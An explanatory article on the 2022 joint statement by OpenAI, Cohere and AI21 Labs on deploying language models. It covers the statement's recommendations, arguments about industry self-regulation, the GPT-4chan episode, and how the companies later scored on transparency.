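# The June 2022 joint statement by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs on deploying language models

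## Where the statement came from and what it recommends

The Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment is a statement of about one page that three artificial intelligence companies, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published on 2 June 2022. It makes seven recommendations, none of them legally binding, to organisations that develop large language models or let others use them. Two concern deliberate misuse, two concern unintended harm, and three concern people these organisations should consult, inform or protect.

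A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch, 2021) compared the training task to a phone's autocomplete, which predicts the next word from the words so far. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could write convincing essays and computer code from few or no examples. It also produced racist and sexist text and plausible falsehoods.

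From June 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing the model openly. A customer's software uses the API to send text, called the prompt, to a model on the provider's computers and receives text back. Open release means publishing the model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone can run it outside the developer's control. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for preferring the API: sales would pay for research, the models were too large for most small organisations to run, and the company could withdraw access from a customer who did harm but could not recall a published model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave its name to this kind of controlled, arm's-length use.

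OpenAI's rivals soon began selling access to language models too. In August 2021 AI21 Labs let anyone who signed up use Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, through an API. VentureBeat (2021) reported Cohere's general launch on 15 November that year, in some cases at a fraction of its rivals' prices. Three days later OpenAI (2021) removed its waiting list.

Other developers had chosen differently, according to *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a survey of the field that Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) published sixteen days before the joint statement. Meta and the research collective EleutherAI favoured broadly open release, while Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. The three companies behind the statement thus shared a business model as well as a technology, and they assume that business model in most of their recommendations.

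### From a workshop to a joint text

The idea that the first developers of large language models should set norms for others predates the statement by about twenty months. On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the meeting in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. Participants suggested that the leading developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results, and widely agreed that those developers should use their position to set norms responsibly.

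They were less sure what the norms should contain. They listed several ways to counter harmful bias: changing the training data, filtering the output with a second model, learning from human feedback, and testing before deployment. They did not think any of these would fully solve the problem. Some doubted that a company like OpenAI had the standing to settle such questions for society.

The workshop participants' guess about when other developers would catch up with OpenAI was close, since AI21 Labs launched a model of GPT-3's size ten months after the workshop. By June 2022 OpenAI's early lead had ended, and two of the three companies that issued the statement, Cohere and AI21 Labs, were the later developers the participants had expected.

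On 3 March 2022, eight OpenAI employees published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, a post about what they had learned from nearly two years of selling access to the company's models. Miles Brundage, who was listed first, had also co-written the workshop report. The post said that OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies with the model. Early on, it had capped the length of generated texts because it expected long fake articles, but a pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI did not break down the hundreds or estimate how many other actors it had missed, so the figure is evidence that misuse happened,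 but not that the company caught most of it.

Near the end of the March post, the employees mentioned that OpenAI was discussing these issues with other companies that deployed language models, but they did not name them. Three months later Cohere and AI21 Labs signed the joint statement. The statement mentions neither the workshop nor the post, so the idea that it grew out of them is an inference. It is an easy one to make, because the post and the statement's recommendations both cover enforcement, the limits of testing and the welfare of labelers.

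### Prohibit misuse

The first recommendation is to publish usage guidelines, which are a provider's rules on what customers may do with its model. The guidelines should prohibit material harm to individuals, communities and society, such as through spam, fraud or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). They should also ban high-risk uses, such as classifying people by race, religion or other protected characteristics, and name the fields of use that need extra scrutiny. The three companies leave each provider to decide which fields those are.

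Second, providers should build systems to enforce those rules. The companies name four measures, all of which rely on the model staying on the provider's computers.

A rate limit caps how many requests a customer may send in a given time. Each request includes a key that identifies the customer's account, so the provider can count requests and refuse any over the limit. The cap applies regardless of what the requests contain, and it hampers uses that need a high volume of them, such as spam.

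A content filter is a second model that reads text and judges whether it breaks the rules. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) described an early filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. The company had set it to err on the side of caution, which meant more false alarms. Two months after the joint statement, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explained in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* how OpenAI built a more elaborate filter. They first defined five categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and graded severity within them, so that a call to kill members of a group is rated more severe than a claim that they are dishonest.

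The team then needed examples of harmful text, which is rare. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. The team therefore ran the current filter over a large random sample of real traffic, with personal details masked. They sent human labelers some text chosen at random, some that the filter rated as probably harmful, and some that it rated closest to the borderline. They used the labels to train the next version of the filter, then repeated the process.

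The filter was useful but imperfect. Earlier versions rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team added 69,000 artificial examples to teach the filter that naming a group is not an insult, and the filter's average score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

Application approval means that a customer must show the provider a finished product before releasing it to real users. OpenAI's reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse, according to the company's 2020 launch post. According to *Going live*, a chapter in a Packt handbook for developers, anyone whose unapproved application had more than five users could lose their API key without warning. AI21 Labs' *Responsible use*, in a copy from August 2024, lets customers go live without prior approval but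 reserves the right to suspend them afterwards. The recommendation allows both approaches, because the companies wrote only that enforcement "may include" the measures on their list.

The last of the four is monitoring for anomalous activity. The provider watches for traffic that does not fit the declared use, such as a sudden jump in volume or a run of outputs flagged by the filter, and investigates it. Monitoring can catch misuse that nobody thought to prohibit, which matters because OpenAI had not planned for much of the misuse it had seen.

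### Mitigate unintentional harm

A model can also cause harm that nobody intends. The third recommendation is to reduce harmful behaviour in advance by evaluating the model comprehensively, minimising sources of bias in the training text, and using techniques such as learning from human feedback.

Testers evaluate a model by giving it a fixed set of prompts and scoring the answers. In March OpenAI had acknowledged that the available tests were weak. Some measured a single thing, such as gender bias about occupations. Others grouped everything together as "toxicity", or used multiple-choice questions for a product whose customers wanted free text. Filtering hateful text out of the training data can also introduce new biases through what it removes. OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively than it might have, because it had thought of the model as an internal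 research project.

Learning from human feedback was the newest of the three techniques. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 with 40 contractors, in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. From these rankings the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a person would prefer.
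3. The language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original. When the researchers asked for respectful language, it gave about 25% fewer toxic outputs. It did not improve significantly on two standard tests of bias. A provider that relied on human feedback alone would therefore have done little to reduce bias, one of the harms the three companies stress most. Ouyang and colleagues also pointed out that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

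Since prevention will always be incomplete, the fourth recommendation is to document known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, along with safety advice for the model and for particular uses. One established format is the model card, a short standard description of a model and its limits. VentureBeat pointed to Google's version in its coverage the next day. Documentation doesn't change the model, so it helps only customers who read it and act on it, for example by adding a human check where the model is weak.

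### Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders

The fifth recommendation, to build teams with diverse backgrounds and seek broad input, is the least specific of the seven. The companies recommend this because unchecked models may reinforce biases or fail to work for some groups. One example comes from the 2020 workshop. Some marginalised groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, so a filter that blocks those words silences the people it should protect. Someone from such a group is more likely to notice this problem before launch.

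Sixth, providers should publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse, so that good practice spreads through the industry. OpenAI's March post is an example. A provider that has read about the medical spam can check its own traffic for it without having to experience the problem first.

The seventh recommendation is to treat all labour in the supply chain with respect. It follows from the second and third, because content filters and human feedback both depend on people who read what models write. For filters, this includes graphic violence, self-harm and sexual material involving children. OpenAI had called protecting these labelers' mental health "an industry-wide challenge". The joint statement calls for high standards for in-house reviewers and well-specified standards for vendors, the outside firms that supply labelers. Its one concrete example is that labelers should be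 able to opt out of a given task, which would let a worker decline a batch of violent text. The companies do not say that the worker should keep the same pay or be offered other work, and without that an opt-out may be hard to use.

### An illustration: a marketing-text tool

In this invented example, a small firm wants to sell a tool for writing advertisements. A user types in facts about a product, the tool sends them to a provider's API, and the API returns a draft.

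The firm starts with the usage guidelines (the first recommendation) and finds nothing against the plan. OpenAI encourages copywriting tools, with restrictions, according to rules a customer quoted in the forum thread *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*. AI21 Labs uses almost this case as an example in its own rules. The tool's users must know that a machine wrote the draft, and may then present it as their own. While building, the firm reads the provider's documentation (the fourth), learns that the model invents facts, and makes users confirm each draft before they can export it. The provider's testing and human-feedback training (the third) have already shaped the model the firm is renting.

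The second measure is approval before launch. In the API's early years, OpenAI's review form asked developers for a video of the application at work, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, and for the limits on text length and the planned safeguards. OpenAI typically replied within two business days. A tool that accepts only product facts and returns a short text would be approved more easily than one that accepts any prompt, because OpenAI regarded open-ended applications as especially prone to misuse.

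Some weeks later, one user of the tool generates thousands of testimonials from imaginary patients for a herbal cure. The content filter may well pass them, since each is polite and falls under none of its five categories. The rate limit slows the user down, but monitoring has the best chance of exposing the scheme, because the testimonials are so numerous and repetitive. The provider can then cut off the firm's key, though this also stops every honest user of the tool. If the provider follows the sixth recommendation and publishes an account of the episode, other providers will know what to look for. The remaining two recommendations apply less directly. A more diverse team (the fifth) might have foreseen the scheme, and the labelers who sort such texts for the next filter need decent working conditions (the seventh).

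### What kind of document it is

The three companies issued the statement under their own names, with no individual authors listed, and each posted the text. OpenAI's version, *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), also included statements of support from five other organisations. The companies called the practices "preliminary" and expected them "to change significantly over time". They promised to update the practices together with the broader community but gave no date.

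The companies also acknowledged that they had drawn the principles from their experience with APIs, and hoped the principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy", including open release. That hope is reasonable for about half of the content. A developer who publishes a model's weights can still test it, clean its training data, document its faults and treat labelers well. Enforcing rules on use is harder because, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out, a developer who hosts a model can monitor use, limit it and revoke access, but loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assigns the remaining enforcement to the platforms that distribute such models and the businesses that run them. The joint statement makes no recommendations to either in that role.

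The joint statement contains no thresholds, deadlines or checks on compliance. The companies call for "comprehensive model evaluation" but list no tests and set no score below which a provider should hold a model back. They call for high standards for working conditions but let each provider set them. They name nobody to verify that providers, including themselves, follow the recommendations.

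## The case for shared company norms and the objection that this was self-regulation

Three OpenAI employees, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can push every AI company to spend less on safety than it would like, and that companies can sometimes escape this by cooperating. Their argument explains why rival companies might need something like the joint statement. The statement does not cite the paper, but Miles Brundage also co-wrote OpenAI's March 2022 post on misuse.

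### Why competition can make companies careless

Developing AI responsibly takes time and money. A company has to select its data, test its system and study the likely effects, and it may have to give up some lucrative uses. In older industries, customers, courts and regulators also make carelessness expensive. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a neural network is. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, so it costs the seller little. There were few rules specific to AI, and writing good ones takes detailed technical knowledge.

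Competition makes this worse. If one company cuts its testing to launch sooner, its rivals fall behind, so they cut their testing too. Each company ends up in roughly the position it would have held anyway, but with a riskier product. This is a collective action problem, because all the companies would gain if all took care, but each gains by taking less care than the others. The argument holds only if being first is a large advantage. The paper concedes that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle.

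Askell and colleagues modelled the choice as a game in which each of two companies either takes care or cuts corners. These invented numbers show what one company earns in each case:

| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company takes care** | 8 | 1 |
| **Company cuts corners** | 6 | 3 |

Suppose a company thinks its rival will take care with probability p. On average, taking care earns the company 8p + 1(1 − p) and cutting corners earns it 6p + 3(1 − p), so taking care earns more whenever p is above one half. The same payoffs therefore lead a company to take care if it thinks its rival is 70% likely to do so (5.9 against 5.1), and to cut corners if it puts the chance at 30% (3.9 against 3.1).

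The paper names five factors that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a term in this sum:

- **High trust:** p is higher.
- **Shared upside:** companies earn more when both take care (the 8 rises).
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses less to a careless rival (the 1 rises).
- **Low advantage:** a careless company gains less from a careful rival (the 6 falls).
- **Shared downside:** companies do worse when both cut corners (the 3 falls).

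If the 6 becomes a 9, however, cutting corners is the better choice at every value of p, so reassurance about the rival won't change a company's decision. A statement of shared intentions can help only companies that would rather match a rival's care than exploit it. Companies are more likely to prefer matching when they deal with each other repeatedly, because one that exploits a rival today can expect retaliation later.

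### Three rival API sellers

The joint statement was better placed to change trust than any other factor. By signing the same text, each company told the other two which practices it thought right. Askell and colleagues believed that common knowledge of a shared concern could be critical for starting cooperation. They also thought trust depends on openness about what companies do, and API sellers see only part of each other's conduct. Cohere can read OpenAI's usage guidelines, but it can't see how many rule-breakers OpenAI misses. The statement's recommendation to disclose lessons about misuse would provide some of this missing information if the companies followed it.

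The statement could also help all sellers of language models a little, since they all gain if businesses come to see the models as safe to build on and if sellers share what they learn about misuse. But customers influence the size of the market far more than a page of recommendations does.

The joint statement could do little to stop providers from losing customers when they review applications before launch. Review keeps customers waiting, and a developer whose application is rejected may go to a rival. A provider would lose fewer of these developers only if its rivals rejected the same applications. But each provider chooses which fields need extra scrutiny, so one may accept in good faith an application that another rejects.

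The statement also did little to reduce the advantage of defecting. A seller that skips some tests may launch a month earlier, and the only penalty is embarrassment if someone can show that it broke a rule it signed. Askell and colleagues warned that an unclear agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. The statement's call for "comprehensive model evaluation" has this weakness because it lists no tests.

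If all three companies cut corners, they might all face lawsuits, a public backlash or strict legislation. They would have little control over the damage, which would depend mostly on courts, customers and legislators.

The model also predicts a stronger temptation to defect among close competitors, because a small gain in speed can change who leads. By June 2022 AI21 Labs had matched GPT-3's size and Cohere was undercutting its rivals' prices. The statement therefore mainly affected trust, in a market where the temptation to defect was probably strong.

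Askell and colleagues were cautious about self-regulation. They compared the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice, with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, and they suggested this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose sanctions. The joint statement had no inspectors and no regulator to back it, so their comparison gives little reason to expect much of it.

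### What the endorsers said

OpenAI printed the five endorsements below the joint statement. Anthropic, another developer of language models, wrote that the models have "significant inherent safety issues" and called the practices an important step in minimising harm. John Bansemer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed "these and other efforts" and called the principles an important contribution to the global conversation. On its website, CSET described his comments as showing support.

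Google called the statement "a thoughtful step taken by these AI providers" and affirmed the importance of analysing models and training data to reduce harm, bias and misrepresentation. Microsoft wrote that the industry must keep collaborating and sharing good practice, and should learn from academia, civil society and government. Percy Liang, director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), commended the three companies for taking a first step. He added that much work remained, that more voices should be included, and that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

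All five organisations praised the statement, but none committed to following it. Google referred to "these AI providers" as if it were not one of them, although it was developing its own large language models. The lack of a commitment matters little for the two research centres, but it gives rivals less reason to trust Anthropic, Google and Microsoft than if they had promised to take the same care. VentureBeat thought the support might indicate an emerging consensus among commercial developers. If so, they agreed on what good practice looks like, which is easier than agreeing to adopt it.

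It is also unclear which part of Google gave its support. OpenAI's page attributes the endorsement to "Google", but VentureBeat listed "Google Cloud Platform", the company's cloud computing business. So did the editor's note to *Cohere releases LLM best practices with OpenAI and AI21 Labs*, a post by Radical Ventures, a Cohere investor. If only the cloud business gave its support, the endorsement is weaker evidence of the intentions of Google's own model developers.

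### Abstract rules that nobody enforces

Published criticism of the joint statement itself is scarce. The main example is an article VentureBeat ran the next day, which was mostly a summary. VentureBeat called the recommendations "rather abstract" and noted that there was no real way to enforce them, even among companies that signed up. It expected the recommendations on stakeholders to be the hardest to follow, citing the dispute in which the heads of Google's AI ethics team lost their jobs.

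VentureBeat also suggested that the companies might be aligning themselves early with the European Union's AI Act, which it called "soft compliance". The Act was still being drafted, and VentureBeat expected it to have worldwide effects around 2025, as the EU's data protection law had after 2018.

Although the recommendations are abstract, even vague public promises give outsiders something to hold companies to. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), for example, cited the joint statement as a case of developers themselves calling for transparency. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues showed that loosely worded promises can be checked in detail. They divided eight later commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and searched each company's publications for evidence. A promise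 to prioritise research on societal risks became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children.

Someone could treat the joint statement the same way, by checking whether a provider publishes usage guidelines or lets labelers opt out of a task. But Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what evidence was enough, and they advised policymakers to seek more precise commitments.

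The suggestion that the statement was soft compliance is a weaker objection. VentureBeat offered it as one way of seeing the initiative and gave no evidence of what the companies intended. Early compliance isn't obviously a fault, either, since a provider that documents its model's weaknesses before any law requires it helps its customers in the meantime. The motive would matter more if the companies used the statement to argue for a weaker law.

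Other critics objected to self-regulation in AI generally. Merve Hickok, an AI policy specialist who lectures at the University of Michigan, told Wired in February 2023 that "some things need to be mandated" because companies otherwise continue to put profit ahead of rights and communities. She was talking about AI companies as a whole, not the joint statement. The University of Michigan School of Information reprinted the remark in *When it comes to AI, companies will "push for profit over rights"* (2023).

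### Who should write the norms

Liang's reservation was about procedure. His endorsement referred readers to a post from the previous month, in which he and colleagues had argued that developers should not each set their own policy on releasing foundation models (Stanford's term for large models, including language models, that people can adapt to many uses). They cited Askell and colleagues on the collective action problem. They were more concerned with how the community should decide on a release policy than with what a good one would contain. They thought a body dominated by developers would be unlikely to gain public trust, "and rightfully so".

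They proposed a review board with members from academia, industry and civil society. It would work as follows:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher applies, explaining the aim, the kind of access needed and the plan for handling ethical and security risks.
3. At least three reviewers, one of them the developer, assess the proposal, and the board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it.
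4. The developer makes the final decision and, if it approves, gives the researcher access.

Norms would develop gradually from many such decisions, much as case law does. A developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know.

The three companies wrote general principles first and then invited others to get in touch. The statement names no customer, labeler or civil society group that helped to draft it. In their defence, the companies knew things that outsiders did not, because they had watched customers misuse their models. Liang and colleagues accepted part of this argument, since they thought a board without developers might achieve little and lose touch with reality. These are good reasons to include companies in the drafting, but they don't justify leaving everyone else out.

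CRFM's proposed board would have followed a more open procedure, but it would not have been a substitute for the joint statement. It covered only researchers' access to models, and the post set aside deployment in products, which is the statement's main subject. The board would also have left the final decision with the developer.

### Developers outside the agreement

On 3 June 2022, the day after the three companies published their statement, a machine learning researcher named Yannic Kilcher released a YouTube video about a model he called GPT-4chan. As Andrey Kurenkov recounted in The Gradient (2022), Kilcher had further trained GPT-J, an existing language model, on posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board where many users express racist and antisemitic views. He then had bots pose as people and post the model's output on the board.

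*‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reported that ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts on the board. Some users suspected that a government agent was behind them. Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Kilcher ran the model himself, so none of the joint statement's enforcement measures could apply to him. He did follow its recommendation to document the model's weaknesses. In his model card, he warned of hate speech and strongly advised against deploying the model without strict limits, but he had already used it to post on 4chan. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

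Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their consent. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown any actual harm, or any likely harm that existing models could not also cause. Kurenkov answered that a model already trained to produce hate speech saves work for anyone who wants to build a bot that posts it. That is a fair answer about releasing the model, but the damage done by the posts is harder to show because the board was already full of similar ones.

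On 21 June Liang and his Stanford colleague Rob Reich circulated an open letter condemning the deployment. Hundreds of researchers and developers signed it, including Brundage and Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive. So within weeks of the joint statement, senior people at two of the companies behind it had signed a letter stating that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying such models responsibly.

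The letter was still a way of creating one. Askell and colleagues listed public praise and criticism among the incentives that can change developers' behavior, and Hugging Face acted within days of the first complaints. But criticism came too late to stop the posts or the downloads. It also does little to deter someone who does not mind it, and Kurenkov thought Kilcher had wanted or at least expected to provoke people.

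*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), published seven months after the joint statement, noted that one possible safeguard "assumes comparable open-source model developers do not exist", and described norms on releasing models as still in flux. Norms among API sellers can still make misuse less convenient, since a spammer who loses access must find another model and run it, but this protection weakens as open models improve.

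### Compliance and the effect on law

Supporters and critics of such statements disagree partly about whether companies keep norms that nobody enforces. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, which carried no penalties and no system of monitoring, and found very uneven results. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

These figures measure what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as inaction. They also don't show what the companies would have done without making any promise. Still, they are evidence against the claims that voluntary commitments are always empty and that a public promise is enough.

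Norms may also weaken after companies adopt them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observed that when one laboratory lowers its safety standards, market incentives push the others to follow, which is the race Askell and colleagues had described. Its example was Anthropic, one of the five endorsers, which revised its own safety policy without consulting the people affected. Outside observers saw the revision as a significant weakening.

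The other question is whether voluntary norms help bring about binding rules or delay them. They could help legislators by showing which measures are workable. The two approaches can also develop together. At the 2020 workshop that Tamkin and colleagues summarised, some participants wanted leading developers to set norms, and the discussion also included a suggestion for laws requiring disclosure of AI-generated text.

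Evidence from environmental policy suggests that self-regulation can delay government regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter government rules. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), people gave their views on strict measures, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, before and after reading that either half or all of the companies in an industry would use containers with either 30% or 70% recycled content. The number of companies taking part affected people's views more than how much the companies promised.

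*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) describes a competing hypothesis that corporate action raises public support for legislation. One possible reason is that a practice seems more reasonable as a legal requirement once some companies have adopted it.

If the results on packaging also hold for AI, three companies acting without the rest of the industry would have done little to reduce demand for regulation. Statements of support from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic could have made the effort look closer to industry-wide, even though none of them had promised to change anything.

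## What the three companies did afterwards

The evidence on whether OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs followed their own seven recommendations is uneven. OpenAI has published the most, and journalists have scrutinized it most closely. AI21 Labs has answered long questionnaires about its practices. Cohere declined in both 2024 and 2025 to take part in the most detailed outside comparison of AI developers, so there is little evidence on whether it followed several of the recommendations.

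### What the transparency index measures

That comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a company discloses how it built its main model, what the model can do, what risks it carries, and how people use it. Two researchers score each answer separately, giving one point for each yes, then settle their disagreements and let the company respond.

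The index's method has changed twice. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. For the third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote most of the questions. Of the 100, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same.

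| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| **AI21 Labs** | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| **Cohere** | 34 | declined | declined |
| **Average of all companies scored** | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second place to second-to-last and AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

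AI21 Labs' score rose partly because the company was willing to report on itself. It gained 50 points in the year when companies first wrote their own reports. In 2025 it gained another 19 between the researchers' first scoring and the final one, the largest such change of any company. The stricter questions may also explain part of OpenAI's fall, but not all of it, because OpenAI also stopped disclosing some information. For example, it named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025.

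The index scores companies on what they disclose rather than what they do, so AI21 Labs earned points in 2025 for stating that it had no reward scheme for people who report flaws and no formal whistleblower policy. Percy Liang, who endorsed the joint statement, co-wrote all three editions of the index and was a consultant to Microsoft, another endorser, until May 2023. These ties seem unlikely to favour one of the three companies over another, and the researchers publish their reason for each score, so anyone can check their reasoning.

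Six of the 2025 questions come close to what the joint statement recommends. The answers are in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* and Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*:

| Did the company disclose this in 2025? | OpenAI | AI21 Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses it permits and prohibits | Yes | Yes |
| How it enforces those rules | No | Yes |
| How often it enforces them | No | No |
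| How it handles reports of misuse | No | Yes |
| Labelers' pay, location and protections | No | Yes |
| Guidance for customers on responsible use | Yes | Yes |

On this table AI21 Labs looks like the more faithful of the two. Its lead shrinks once one reads the answers.

### Usage rules and enforcement

Both companies most clearly met the recommendation to publish usage guidelines. By 2025, every other company in the index had also published them, including those with the lowest scores. Wan and colleagues attribute this to regulators' expectations and ordinary business practice, so the guidelines are weak evidence of the joint statement's influence.

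Developers agree less about what to prohibit. Kevin Klyman, who also works on the index, compared the policies of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) and counted 127 distinct restrictions. In 2025 OpenAI applied one set of policies to ChatGPT, its API and its other services. AI21 Labs banned spam, malware and impersonation. It also banned medical and financial advice, which goes beyond the joint statement's recommendations. Cohere appears in the index only in 2023, when it met 40% of the criteria on usage policy, compared with 80% for OpenAI and 20% for AI21 Labs.

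Enforcement is harder to judge. In 2024 OpenAI explained that it used both human reviewers and automated classifiers, that it warned, suspended or banned customers who kept breaking the rules, and that it investigated anomalies in API traffic. This closely matches the joint statement's list. A year later, when asked about enforcement, OpenAI answered that the model can refuse to make an image if a prompt may violate its policies. Wan and colleagues rightly treat this as a loss of transparency, but OpenAI had probably not stopped enforcing its rules. Elsewhere in the same 2025 report, when asked about attacks on its products, it described live monitoring for high-risk requests and action against individual accounts.

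AI21 Labs got the point for enforcement with a single sentence about automated checks, human review, warnings and suspensions. The sentence may be true, but it is poor evidence of what the company does because it matches, word for word, the sample answer that the researchers had supplied with the question.

AI21 Labs' main model in 2025, Jamba 1.6, was an open release, so the company had partly moved away from the business model that the joint statement's enforcement measures depend on.

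### The end of review before launch

OpenAI dropped one of those measures, its review of applications before launch, nine months after signing. It announced the change on 1 March 2023 in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, the same post in which it opened the model behind ChatGPT to API customers. The company wrote that better automated monitoring had made this possible. Gizmodo (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the change on Twitter in the same sentence as "more developer-friendly" terms of service. A spokesperson gave TechCrunch (2023) a second reason: "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process".

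The decision does not break the joint statement, which lists approval only as something enforcement "may include". But approval was the only listed measure that works before an application reaches the public. Rate limits, content filters and monitoring act on traffic, so they help only once people are using the product.

The high approval rate that the spokesperson cited doesn't show that review was useless, because developers may have built safer products knowing that OpenAI would inspect them, and some with bad intentions may never have applied. The few applications that OpenAI rejected may also have been the most important ones to stop. The argument that monitoring had improved is stronger in principle, since monitoring can catch customers who change their products after approval, but the announcement supports it only with a remark in parentheses.

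Commercial pressure probably played a part too, since OpenAI was about to offer its most popular model to many more developers. One would expect a company to drop this kind of safeguard if Askell and colleagues' argument about competition is right, although OpenAI may have sincerely believed that it had found a better safeguard.

### Testing, documentation and outside advice

Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 index tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, and OpenAI and AI21 Labs were two of them. OpenAI was also one of three companies that published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

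OpenAI has gone beyond the joint statement in one respect, since the statement sets no level of risk at which a provider should hold a model back. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of a voluntary reporting scheme, OpenAI explained that it rates its models in several risk categories and requires safeguards for any that reach "High". An internal Safety Advisory Group applied these ratings to o3, OpenAI's main model in the 2025 index, and found it below High in all three categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of these categories covers bias, a main concern of the joint statement.

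AI21 Labs disclosed more about bias. It described removing toxic text from its training data and told the researchers that it asks human evaluators to rate the model's answers for Western, political and socio-economic bias, among other faults. The evaluators write better versions of poor answers, which the company uses in later training, and then compare the new version of the model with the old. OpenAI wrote that it used its content filter and other safety classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive material out of its training data, but it got no points for this because it did not give substantive information about all of its data processing.

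No company in the index disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it runs. A model trained on the test questions may score well by reproducing memorized answers. Without knowing the overlap, outsiders cannot tell whether any company's evaluation is "comprehensive", as the joint statement recommends.

OpenAI publishes a guide to safety practices for its customers, and AI21 Labs has a page on responsible use for its own. OpenAI also lets API customers use its content filter for free.

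The advice to build diverse teams and seek broad input is the hardest to check because the index has no question about who works on a model. AI21 Labs reported regular meetings about risks with the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), two AI safety firms and selected customers. OpenAI's answer was narrower, citing its internal advisory group. Neither company mentioned anyone from the groups for whom, in the joint statement's words, a model might "fail to work".

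### Reports of misuse and of misbehaving agents

The index gave a point for misuse reporting to companies with a stated procedure for handling incidents. AI21 Labs got the point and OpenAI did not, although OpenAI has told the public far more about misuse. AI21 Labs gave an email address, promised a first reply within 72 hours and said that it does not publish the results. The index counts that disclosure as a form of transparency, but the joint statement recommends publishing lessons about misuse, which AI21 Labs' procedure does not provide for.

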